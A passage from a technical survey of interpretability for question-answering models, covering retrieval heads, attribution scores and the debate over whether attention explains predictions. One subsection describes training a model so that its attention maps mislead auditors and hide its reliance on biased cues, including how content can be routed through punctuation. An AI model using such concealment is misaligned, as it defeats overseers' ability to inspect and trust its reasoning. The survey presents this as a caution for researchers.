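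The trees would also be harder to keep readable with a generative reader. VEQA reads each passage separately, so with 20 inputs of 130 tokens, one head's matrices have 20 × 130² = 338,000 entries. A generative reader takes all 20 passages in one prompt of perhaps 2,600 tokens, and even with the causal mask, one head has about 3.4 million usable entries. Many of these link one passage to another, which can't happen in DPR's reader. The same fact may also occur in several passages, so a tree that adds each word once might not show that the reader used two copies.

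Even the baseline would need replacing, since most generative models do not train on filling gaps and have no [MASK] token.

### Tools for retrieval-augmented generation

Most recent tools are for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual name for systems with a generative reader. The two closest to VEQA in aim cover both modules, but neither uses attention matrices.

*RAGTrace* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites VEQA as a predecessor and presents an interactive tool that sorts questions into four kinds of problem: failed retrieval, sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, errors in the generated answer, and faults in the reference answer. In the paper's worked example, a system has to name the dog in *Tom and Jerry*. The tool shows that the passages about "Spike" are scattered and ranked too low, and the user then tries another search method and compares the results.

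The scores behind these displays come from text-vector similarity, citations and the model's stated or internal confidence. They can show that an answer and a passage are similar, but not that the model took the answer from that passage. Some of the formulas also look doubtful. As printed, the score for generation errors is the average of the model's mean confidence and the share of wrong citations, so a more confident answer counts as more anomalous. Eleven participants rated the tool 6.18 out of 7, but Cheng and colleagues did not have anyone else check whether the participants' fixes worked.

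Randl and colleagues measure influence more directly. For the retriever, they use integrated gradients with the relevance score as the target, so the attributions concern the match between question and passage. For the generator, they use Shapley values. A passage's Shapley value for an answer token is the average change in that token's probability when the passage is added to the prompt, taken over all combinations of the other passages. Ten passages have 1,024 combinations, so the method runs 100 of them and estimates the rest. Generating and explaining one answer took 27.7 seconds on average.

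They used these scores to compare the passages the retriever ranked highest with those the generator used. They tested two retrievers and three generators of 7 to 12 billion parameters on three datasets, with ten passages per question. Depending on the combination, the retriever's top passage was not among roughly the three most influential on the answer for 16.0% to 77.5% of questions.

Randl and colleagues call this wasted retrieval, but some of it may be harmless. In their example about the screenwriter of the film *May*, the retrieved passages come from the same Wikipedia article. When several passages contain the same fact, the generator can use any of them, so the passage the retriever ranked highest may have little influence even though nothing is wrong with it.

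They also summarise the agreement in one number, WARG. It takes the mean retriever score of the passages the generator used, subtracts the mean score of the others, and divides by the largest difference possible for that number of used passages. Suppose five passages have retriever scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the generator uses the first and third. The means are 4 and 2.33, a difference of 1.67. The largest possible difference, from using the first two, is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, so WARG is 1.67 / 2.5 = 0.67. On one dataset, answers containing the correct label were more than twice as likely to have a high WARG as a low one, and on another they were more than four times as likely. Easy questions could explain both the high WARG and the correct answers.

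This method shows which passage influenced which word of the answer, but not through which layers or links, as VEQA was meant to show. Its advantage is that each generator score comes from running the model without some of the passages. The "fifty shades" case lacks this kind of check.

Other recent work addresses parts of the same problem. *RAG-X* (2026) sorts medical questions by whether the retriever found the answer and whether the generator kept to the retrieved text, which separates lucky guesses from answers based on evidence. *RAGExplorer* (2026) is a visual system for comparing RAG systems. *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) does use attention, averaged over the tokens of each passage, but only as one alternative to its main method, which changes the input and measures the effect.

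*Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting* (2026) uses explanations of the retriever to improve retrieval. It averages each question word's integrated-gradients score over the top passages, then has a language model rewrite the question, treating low-scoring words as candidates for clarification. Rewriting a question requires no retraining, so this kind of improvement can be tested without the dozens of GPUs that Shao and colleagues lacked.

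## Heads that find the answer in a long context

Removing a passage from the prompt and running the model again shows whether the answer depended on that passage, but not which heads carried the information. A generative reader with 8 billion parameters has about a thousand heads. Since 2024, researchers have searched for the few, called retrieval heads, that fetch an answer from a long prompt. Despite their name, these heads are part of the reader, not the retriever.

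### A sentence planted in irrelevant text

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test. They inserted a short sentence, the needle, into a long irrelevant text and asked a question that only the needle answered. In one example, the needle named eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in sunny weather as the best activity in San Francisco.

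While the model generates its answer, they check every head at every token. A head counts as copying a token if two conditions hold:

- The token with the head's largest attention weight lies in the needle.
- That token is the same as the one the model is generating.

The retrieval score of head h is the share of the needle that it copies:

retrieval score = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

Here k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h is the set of tokens that head h copied. A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 runs per model, using three sets of needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and 10 needle positions.

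In tests of models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, only about 3% to 6% of the heads scored above 0.1, the threshold used for a retrieval head, and 45% to 73% never copied anything. Models derived from the same base model, for example by training it for chat or for longer inputs, had nearly the same retrieval heads, with correlations above 0.8. Correlations between families were below 0.1, which is expected because a head's number is only its position in a list.

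When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less. When only the strongest heads were masked, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. As more heads were masked, it made up fluent answers, such as a recommendation to go to the beach.

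The models also made some errors without any masking, and the retrieval heads behaved differently depending on the type of error. When a model invented an answer, the heads attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, a typical attention sink. When it took its answer from the wrong part of the text, the heads were active but attended to that wrong part. The lookback ratio can't identify a wrong extraction in this way because it treats the whole prompt as one span.

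A more realistic test used questions about news articles too recent for the model to have learned from. Masking retrieval heads in Mistral-7B lowered F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, by up to 23.1%, while masking random heads had no significant effect.

The two conditions are strict, however. A head that gives 0.40 of its weight to a token outside the needle and 0.39 to the correct token scores zero for that step. A head that attends to "villain" while the model generates "Sauron" also scores zero, because the tokens differ. Because the score detects only copying, it can miss other processing that a question answering model often needs to do.

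### Scoring attention from the question

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the copying requirement. Their method, QRHead, measures how much attention the question gives to the relevant text:

QRscore(h) = (1/|q|) · Σ_{i∈q} Σ_{j∈D*} A_h(i, j)

The sums run over the question tokens q and the tokens of the relevant passages D*. If a question has two tokens, and in a given head one puts 0.3 of its attention on the relevant passage and the other puts 0.1, the head's score is the average, 0.2. The calculation requires labels for the relevant passages but doesn't use an answer or the generated text.

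One study scored the heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 70 questions about long chat histories, then removed the top 32 of the model's 1,024 heads. The model then failed the needle test almost completely. Removing the top 32 heads by the copying score did much less damage, even though that score comes from the needle test itself. The two top-32 lists shared only 8 heads, but the top-64 lists shared 32, so the two scores partly find the same heads and rank them differently.

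Zhang and colleagues applied in-context re-ranking, including its correction with an empty question, to the selected heads only. They used 16 heads in the three smaller models and 32 in the largest. The table gives NDCG@10, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 11 search datasets. Each model reordered 200 passages that BM25 had found. RankGPT prompts the same model to write out a ranking, and the version in the table ranks one small group of passages at a time.

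| Method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25's own order | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| Attention of all heads | 46.1 | 48.5 | 42.8 | 47.1 |
| QRHead | 48.5 | 49.7 | 44.2 | 50.1 |
| RankGPT | 39.0 | 46.3 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

QRHead has the best average score with the three smaller models. RankGPT scores higher than QRHead with the 70-billion-parameter model, but needs more than 200 generation calls per question. A small MiniLM cross-encoder trained for ranking scored 48.0, higher than Qwen 7B with any of these methods.

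In that comparison, the passages appeared in the prompt in BM25's order, so the best ones tended to come first. With the passages shuffled, QRHead scored 47.5 on Llama 8B, and the attention of all heads scored 42.8. The advantage of selecting heads grew from 1.2 to 4.7 points, presumably because many of the other heads favour certain positions, which had helped when the passages were in BM25's order. Heads selected by the copying score reached 43.4, and 16 random heads reached 37.5.

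Most of QRscore's gain over the copying score comes from its formula rather than from the more realistic questions. On the shuffled passages, heads selected by the copying score scored 43.4, and heads selected by QRscore with realistic questions scored 47.5. When Zhang and colleagues applied QRscore to needle tests instead, the selected heads scored 46.8, so the formula accounts for 3.4 of the 4.1 points gained.

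A model can attend to the right text and still answer incorrectly. On CLIPPER, a test that requires checking claims about whole books, the top five chapters that QRHead selected included 94.6% of the relevant ones with Llama 3B and 98.2% with Llama 70B. Yet given those chapters, the 3B model judged only 24.4% of the claims correctly, compared with 74.1% for the 70B model.

*Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), trains a model to rank passages by the attention scores of selected heads. But a list of heads works only for the model it was selected in. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues selected query-focused heads on eight tasks about company filings, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the heads found on one task also hurt most other tasks in the same model. The task whose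 heads did the most damage when removed varied between models.

### Different heads for different tokens

Both scores average over many examples and produce one fixed list of heads. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead records which heads meet the two copying conditions at each step of a single answer. Its needles contain random strings of characters, which no model could have memorised.

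In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were active in an average step, and 238 of the 1,024 were active at least once. The set of active heads changed quickly. From one token to the next, its Jaccard similarity (the number of heads shared by the two sets divided by the number in either set) averaged only 0.28.

Lin and colleagues also compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 best retrieval heads. The similarity was 0.35, and it fell to 0.12 when they extended the list to 100 heads. They conclude that even a longer list misses most of the active heads.

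The paper's own numbers support the opposite conclusion. If 13 heads are active and all of them are on a list of 100, the similarity is 13/100 = 0.13. A similarity of 0.12 therefore means that the list of 100 contains nearly all the active heads in a typical step. For the list of 20, a similarity of 0.35 means that it contains about 8 or 9 of the 13. The active heads change from token to token, but they mostly come from the same pool of about a hundred, and the remaining heads are rarely active.

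To test whether the momentarily active heads matter, they ran each generation step twice, first to identify the active heads and then to generate the token again with those heads masked. This severely reduced performance on the needle test, far more than masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list or at random. As they masked more of the active heads, other heads from the fixed list took over the copying, but accuracy still fell from 100% to 0% once they had masked 20.

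The comparison favours the active heads in two ways. First, they are selected in the first run using the token that the second run is supposed to produce, while the fixed list is made without that information. Second, the two methods mask the same number of heads only on average. In a step with 30 active heads, the active-head method masks all 30, while the fixed-list method masks about 13.

Copying is too narrow a criterion for questions that need several facts, so on HotpotQA heads were scored by the share of their attention that went to the supporting facts, excluding attention sinks and the most recent tokens. Here too, the active heads changed during generation, and masking them hurt performance the most.

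They then used a small network to predict the five most useful heads at each step from the model's final hidden vector, and gave the model only the text around the tokens those heads attended to. With Llama-3.1-8B, this gave 45.6% exact matches on HotpotQA, compared with 39.8% for five fixed heads. The gain was at most 1.6 points in three other models, and in Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads did better, with 42.8% against 38.4%.

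The answer "Sauron" may consist of several tokens, and different heads may retrieve each one, so tracing it only from the first token's row of the attention matrix can miss heads that mattered for the second.

### What a head adds to the answer

All these scores use only the attention pattern, which shows where a head reads. The head's contribution to the current token's vector also depends on the value vectors and the output matrix. Gema and colleagues built a detector, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), that takes these into account as well.

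Their example is a passage that supports two questions. The model can copy the answer to one, "Eiffel Tower", but has to work out the answer to the other, "Yuki", from the meaning of the passage. In the second case, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and still make the model more likely to generate "Yuki". This adds nothing to the head's copying score, because the two tokens differ. An attention score would rank heads by how strongly they attend to "Eiffel Tower", even if their output had no effect on the chance of generating "Yuki".

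LOCOS starts from the contribution of each prompt token j through one head:

φ(j) = α(j) · (u · f(x_j))

Here α(j) is the attention weight on token j, and f(x_j) is that token's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. The model computes the logit of the correct answer token, "Yuki", by taking the inner product of that token's vector u with the model's final vector. The logit is the token's score before the last softmax. So φ(j) estimates how much token j adds to the logit of "Yuki" through this head.

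The method then compares the relevant span with the rest of the prompt:

S = Σ_{j in span} φ(j) − (n / (N − n)) · Σ_{j outside span} φ(j)

Gema and colleagues illustrate the score with made-up values for a span of n = 12 tokens in a prompt of N = 3,000. The span adds 4.7 to the logit, and the other 2,988 tokens together add 58.3. An average stretch of 12 tokens outside the span therefore adds 58.3 × 12 / 2,988 = 0.23, so the head's score S is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. Without the correction for length, the head would appear to get most of its effect from irrelevant text. The final score averages S over all answer tokens that the model got right.

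To compare detectors, Gema and colleagues used NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions share few or no words with the needle. The copying score of the best head in a model fell from 0.97 on the ordinary needle test to 0.03 on NoLiMa. They neutralised each head by replacing its query vector with the average query vector, so that the head's attention no longer depended on the current token. The table shows the effect of neutralising 50 of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the output shares with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

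| How they selected the 50 heads | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No heads neutralised | 0.401 |
| Copying score, computed on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Copying score, computed on the ordinary needle test | 0.292 |
| Attention only, relevant span against the rest | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Random heads left the result between 0.358 and 0.402 however many they neutralised.

The attention-only row is a control that compares the span with the rest, as LOCOS does, but replaces φ with the plain attention weight. On the same NoLiMa questions, this change alone lowers the result from 0.337 to 0.148. More than half of the improvement over the copying score therefore comes from a better way of counting attention, and the rest comes from including the head's output.

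The benefit of including the output also varies between models. It was large in Qwen3-32B, where neutralising 50 heads chosen with LOCOS lowered ROUGE-L to 0.077, compared with 0.346 for 50 heads chosen by attention alone. LOCOS was also better in Gemma-3-12B, and the two methods were about equal in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, attention alone did better with 20 or more heads neutralised. With 20 heads, ROUGE-L fell to 0.118 for attention alone and to 0.369 for LOCOS.

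One possible cause is that LOCOS compares a head's output directly with the answer's vector u, ignoring how later layers change that output. Gema and colleagues corrected for this with a tuned lens, a learned linear map that estimates how later layers transform a vector. In Gemma-3-27B, the correction closed much of the gap when they neutralised many heads, but it worsened the selection of the first few. They conclude that in this model attention identifies the important heads better than any linear projection they tried.

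The main result could be circular, because the method selects heads that raise the answer's logit and removing them must lower it. To check this, Gema and colleagues neutralised the heads with the most negative scores, which also contribute strongly to the answer's logit, but from irrelevant parts of the prompt. ROUGE-L stayed near its normal level. Neutralising the 50 LOCOS heads left performance on arithmetic and questions about well-known facts almost unchanged, so the model had lost access to the text rather than its general ability to answer.

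The effect carried over to harder reading tasks, though less consistently. In Qwen3-8B, neutralising the 50 heads lowered accuracy on the multi-hop questions of MuSiQue from 0.55 to 0.08. On BABILong, which requires the model to follow an object through a long story, accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.20. But in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B, neutralising the copying heads of Wu and colleagues lowered MuSiQue accuracy more. Across six models and two tasks, neutralising the heads selected by LOCOS caused the largest drop in 6 of 12 cases.

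The heads matter as a group, but the ranking is a weaker guide to the importance of each one. Gema and colleagues also applied activation patching to one head at a time, using runs with and without the needle. Only 2 of the 10 heads with the largest effect in Qwen3-8B were among the top 10 of LOCOS, and only 3 in Gemma-3-12B. Patching one head can miss a contribution that other heads duplicate, and LOCOS can miss a head whose output is useful only after a later feed-forward network transforms it.

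The "Yuki" example also doesn't show where the model makes the connection. An earlier head may already have moved "Yuki" to the position of "Eiffel Tower", in which case a late head only passes the name on. LOCOS would give the late head the same score either way. The ten highest-scoring groups of heads in Qwen3-8B all lie in layers 29 to 34 of 36, so most of the path from the question to the answer comes before them.

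Computing φ for a single answer is easy and gives a score for each link from the generated token to the prompt. Selecting the heads is harder because it requires examples where the answer and the location of the evidence are known.

### When the answer comes from memory

A reader model can also answer "Sauron" from what it learned in training while its heads attend to a passage that contains the name. Much of that knowledge is stored in the model's feed-forward networks, and attention matrices don't show their effect.

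Suppose that after the attention step in some layer, the vector at the current position gives the name in the passage a probability of 0.6 and another name 0.3. After the feed-forward network in the same layer, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.7. This reversal has no effect on any attention matrix up to this point.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, measured such changes in answers that contradict the retrieved text or lack support in it, even though the text is accurate and relevant. They use two scores:

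- The external context score takes the 10% of context tokens that a head attends to most, averages their final vectors, and measures how similar the result is to the final vector of the current token.
- The parametric knowledge score converts the vector before and after a feed-forward network into word probabilities and measures how far apart the two distributions are.

They measure the distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and is 0 when the distributions are identical. In the example with the two names, the divergence is about 0.09 if the remaining 0.1 stays unchanged.

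Sun and colleagues found that 1,006 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B had higher context scores in supported answers than in unsupported ones. In the later layers, the feed-forward networks changed the prediction more when the answer was unsupported. Even in unsupported answers, the heads had usually attended to the right text, and the model lost the information afterwards. An attention map of such an answer would highlight the correct evidence even though the answer was wrong.

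To test whether these correlations were causal, they also intervened on the model. Starting from supported answers, they added noise to the attention scores of copying heads, which they had identified from the heads' value and output matrices. In a separate test, they amplified the late feed-forward networks. Both changes made the supported answers less likely, and the same changes to other heads and networks had a much smaller effect.

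A detector that combines the two scores identified unsupported answers somewhat better than the other methods. On RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with human labels, its AUC was 74.6 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 72.9 for the best other method. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 75.2 and 70.9.

Sun and colleagues describe the scores as intuitive proxies. The "parametric knowledge score" measures how much a feed-forward network changes the prediction. The network may do this by recalling a fact unrelated to the passage, or by drawing the right conclusion from what attention has just brought in, for example when the passage mentions Paris and the answer is "France". The score is equally high in both cases, so it does not isolate parametric knowledge as its name suggests.

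## Does attention explain the answer?

Removing certain attention heads can ruin an answer, but that doesn't settle whether an ordinary attention map explains the answer. Jain and Wallace (2019) began the dispute over this question in *Attention is not Explanation*, claiming that attention weights largely fail as explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied a few months later in *Attention is not not Explanation*.

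Both papers mainly used bidirectional LSTMs, and neither studied transformers. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and carries a running state from each token to the next. A bidirectional LSTM reads in both directions, so each token's vector can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer computes the output from that average. Each input therefore has one row of attention weights to draw as a heat map, whereas BERT-base has 144 matrices.

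### Two requirements

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explains an output, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should give a different output.

For the first requirement, they compared the weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. Their question answering data came from the CNN dataset, in which the reader uses a news article to fill in a missing name, and the first three bAbI tasks, which are artificial puzzles that need one, two or three supporting facts.

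The table gives Kendall's τ, which depends on how often two rankings put a pair of words in the same order. It is 1 if they agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half. Without ties, a value of 0.20 means agreement on 60% of the pairs.

| Dataset | Reader's accuracy | Attention and gradients | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradients, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 64% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
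| bAbI 1 | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI 2 | 48% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI 3 | 62% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

The last column is for models that process each word separately before the attention layer. Agreement is much higher for these models, which supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the recurrent encoder causes the problem. The encoder mixes information from different words, so the heat map shows weights on mixtures as if they were weights on single words. But on question answering, these simpler models were also markedly less accurate.

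Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth either, but argue that the two usually agree with each other much better than either agrees with attention. They also concede that many unimportant words could lower τ even if the rankings agreed on the few words that matter.

For the second requirement, they kept the token vectors fixed and changed only the weights. First they shuffled the weights of each input 100 times. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest for the word "waste" and an alternative set was highest for "was". The model's output was 0.01 in both cases, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). For a large number of texts, they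 found very different weights that gave nearly the same output.

The evidence from question answering is weaker than that from film reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling the weights disturbed the output on the CNN questions, and that in Jain and Wallace's printed question answering examples, the alternative weights highlighted another occurrence of the correct word. A heat map that highlights a different mention of "Sauron" still gives much the same explanation.

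### Removing the most-attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the largest attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. Without rescaling, the averaged vector would shrink in a way that never occurred in training. They tested classifiers that assign a text to one of five or ten classes, such as topics or review ratings, and did not test question answering.

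Removing the most-attended item usually affected the output probabilities more than removing a random one, but it rarely changed the decision. In the recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84.2% to 89.6% of cases, depending on the dataset. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since several sentences may each be enough to show that a text is about sport.

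Serrano and Smith then removed items in ranked order until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the decision responds to each weight. In all 16 models whose encoders mix information from neighbouring words or the whole text, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Ranking by the product of weight and gradient, the idea behind attention attribution, often did slightly better still.

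In models without such an encoder, the attention order was about as good as, or better than, the gradient order. This matches Jain and Wallace's result for simple encoders and suggests that attention is a reasonable guide as long as each vector still represents its own word.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained part of the network computes the weights, and Jain and Wallace cut that part off. They also searched separately for each text, which left a lot of freedom, because a film review has 179 weights on average and the output is a single number. The search doesn't show that any trained model would produce such weights, and Jain and Wallace themselves say that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce them.

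The second objection is that an explanation need not be the only one. A review may contain several phrases that each justify a negative verdict, and pointing to one of them isn't wrong just because another would have worked too. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that requiring a unique explanation makes sense for anyone who wants to know how the model actually reached its output, but they consider the requirement irrelevant when an explanation only has to be plausible.

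In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter tested six binary classification datasets and left question answering to future work. Giving every word the same attention weight lowered the F1 score on AG News only from 0.964 to 0.960. They therefore ruled out that dataset and another news dataset as tests of whether attention explains predictions, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The largest drop, from 0.775 to 0.706, was on hospital records that may indicate diabetes. When they retrained the model with eight random seeds, the weights for patients without diabetes varied widely between seeds, which makes the differences Jain and Wallace found for these patients less remarkable.

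To meet their own first objection, they trained a complete adversarial model with the loss

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

Here ŷ_b and α_b are the original model's predictions and attention weights, and ŷ_a and α_a are the adversary's. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The loss is low when the adversary makes the same predictions with different attention, and λ sets how much the difference in attention counts.

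They then gave both sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word on its own. The table shows its F1 scores on the diabetes task, another hospital task and two sentiment datasets.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
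| Weights from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped a network that had not produced them, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks.

Yet the adversaries support Jain and Wallace more than the reply's title suggests. On IMDb, the adversary in the table had an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original model's. Its predictions differed from the original's by only 0.022 on average, while its attention differed by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.693. The first objection doesn't apply to this adversary because it was a trained model with one set of parameters for all texts.

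The adversary can predict well with such odd weights because its recurrent layers can move information to whichever position receives the attention. Its weights show which vector the model uses but not which word the information came from. The simple network has no recurrent layers, so it processes each word without its context. Its score shows whether the highlighted words are informative in themselves, not whether the original model relied on them.

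Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, add that training an adversary to copy the original model's predictions, including its mistakes, may push the adversary towards the same patterns in the data. They trace the underlying problem to training, which does not reward a classifier for keeping each vector close to its own word. Their remedies include penalising the distance between vector and word and adding the task of predicting hidden words. They report that such training makes attention a more credible explanation in recurrent models.

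Jain and Wallace, and separately Serrano and Smith, showed that a large attention weight in a recurrent network is not enough to identify which word led to an output. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights still contain information about which words matter, and that finding alternative weights for a single text is weak evidence against using attention as an explanation.

### An implausible map can be faithful

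Very little attention to the correct answer seems like further evidence that attention doesn't explain a model's answer. In *Frustratingly Poor Performance of Reading Comprehension Models on Non-adversarial Examples*, Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2019) tested five recurrent models with attention on RACE, a set of English exam questions with four options each. They added the question and its correct answer to the end of each passage. In 27% to 65% of the examples, depending on the model, the answer words received less attention than they would have if every word had the same weight.

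But accuracy hardly changed either, rising by at most two points, from 42% to 44%, although the passage now contained the answer next to the question. The attention weights may therefore have described these readers correctly, since a reader that fails to use the answer should give it little attention. The maps look wrong because the readers were bad.

### What carries over to transformers

The argument about mixed vectors applies to transformers too, since Brunner and colleagues found that BERT's later vectors depend mostly on words other than their own. They also proved that different attention weights in a transformer can give the same output.

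The finding that weights can change without much effect needs separate evidence for transformers. In an LSTM, words exchange information through the recurrent layers and attention only collects the results at the end, whereas in a transformer, attention is the only route between tokens. Removing only the ten largest passage-to-question weights severely impaired Cui and colleagues' BERT reader. Changing the weights in one layer also changes the vectors that later layers use to compute their own weights, so one can't replace a single heat map and keep everything else fixed. Serrano and Smith expected that self-attention and lower layers might behave differently from the layers they tested.

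Two recent studies of language models found mismatches between attention and behaviour. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), the prompt forbids a model to use a certain word. When the model had the strongest tendency to use it, the word's mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 if the model used the word anyway and 0.012 if it complied. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of intervention over 36 matched cases. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour. Both studies average over heads, so they are evidence against using average attention to predict behaviour, but weaker evidence about individual heads.

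### Weights have no sign

An attention weight is never negative, so an attention map can't distinguish a word that supports the answer from one that counts against it. Suppose the answer is "Sauron", and the reader gives "Saruman" a weight of 0.5 and "villain" a weight of 0.3. The link to "villain" raises the probability of "Sauron" by 0.2, and the link to "Saruman" lowers it by 0.1 because it supports a rival answer. The map still shows a thicker line for "Saruman" than for "villain".

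Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens by removing the item with the largest score and checking whether the model's confidence in its prediction moved in the direction the score implied. For raw attention, any rise in confidence counted as a violation. They averaged the results over three ways of removing an item: cutting it out, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a blank.

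The table shows the share of violations for raw attention and for three scores that combine attention with its gradient. Yelp consists of reviews, AG News of news articles, and VQA 2.0 of questions about images.

| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
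| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Adding the sign helps, as Liu and colleagues argue, but adding only the size of the gradient helps at least as much, so the missing sign is not the whole problem. Raw attention also selects items with little influence, and removing one of them can slightly raise or lower the confidence. If the direction were random, half of all cases would be violations, so the 40% rate on VQA 2.0 means that the top weight barely predicts the direction.

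The test counts a tiny rise in confidence the same as a large one. The transformers in the study answered questions about images, and only recurrent and convolutional models were tested on bAbI 1, the one text-based question answering dataset, so the violation rate for a text reader such as DPR's is unknown. Violations became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers to the smaller models, which suggests they may be common in deep readers too. LOCOS avoids the sign problem because it calculates how much a head adds to the answer's score, and that contribution can be negative.

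### Training a model to hide what it uses

Jain and Wallace's alternative weights were artificial, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary had to imitate another model. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes a more practical danger. If a developer penalises attention to certain words during ordinary training, the finished model produces misleading weights on its own. According to Tutek and Šnajder's summary, the model stays accurate, so the misleading weights could keep an auditor from noticing that it exploits a bias in its data.

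This answers the objection that no trained model would produce such weights. If the answer position is not allowed to attend to "villain", a neighbouring comma can take in the word's content in an early layer, and the answer position can then attend to the comma. The map would show attention to punctuation, which a person would probably dismiss as an attention sink.

The paper also reports that people found its deceptive maps believable as explanations. This means that an attention map is poor evidence when the developer has a reason to make it look good. The result doesn't show that typical reader models produce misleading maps, because ordinary training includes no penalty of this kind.

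### One head, several jobs

Even in a model that nobody has tampered with, a head found on one task may do something else on other text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present a tool for inspecting heads across a broad range of text and use it on Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic. Earlier work had identified one early-layer head as part of a mechanism that computes the width of a line. Luger and colleagues found three behaviours in it:

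- From a line break, it attends to the previous line break, which is the known behaviour.
- When the tokenizer splits a long word, it attends from the second part to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret".
- When the tokenizer splits a year, it attends from the last three digits to the first, as from "776" to "1". It does this strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986.

The head's internal vectors formed a separate cluster for each of the three behaviours, so these are unlikely to be variants of a single behaviour. The name "line width head" would be misleading because the head is also active in a sentence about 1776.

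Another head seemed at first to select answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions, but its other uses looked related. It copies content that earlier layers have marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this copying is a single general behaviour, though they are not fully convinced. The same caution applies to labels such as "retrieval head", which researchers usually assign from a narrow test.

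A third head shows that a natural reading of an attention map can be backwards. In 185 sentences such as "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", one city was in a different country. In 98% of cases, the country's name attended more to that city than to any of the other four. A person who saw the strong link would probably take it to mean that the city was in that country.

In another text, about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had moved information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to that position. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The attention map correctly showed which position the head attended to, but the reason for the attention was unrelated to the word "a".

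### Whether heat maps help people

People could still benefit from a heat map that is only roughly right. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested this with 180 students and a network that identifies birds in photographs. One group saw only the network's predictions. Eight other groups also saw explanations, and five of those groups saw heat maps. All the participants then judged when the network would be right or wrong.

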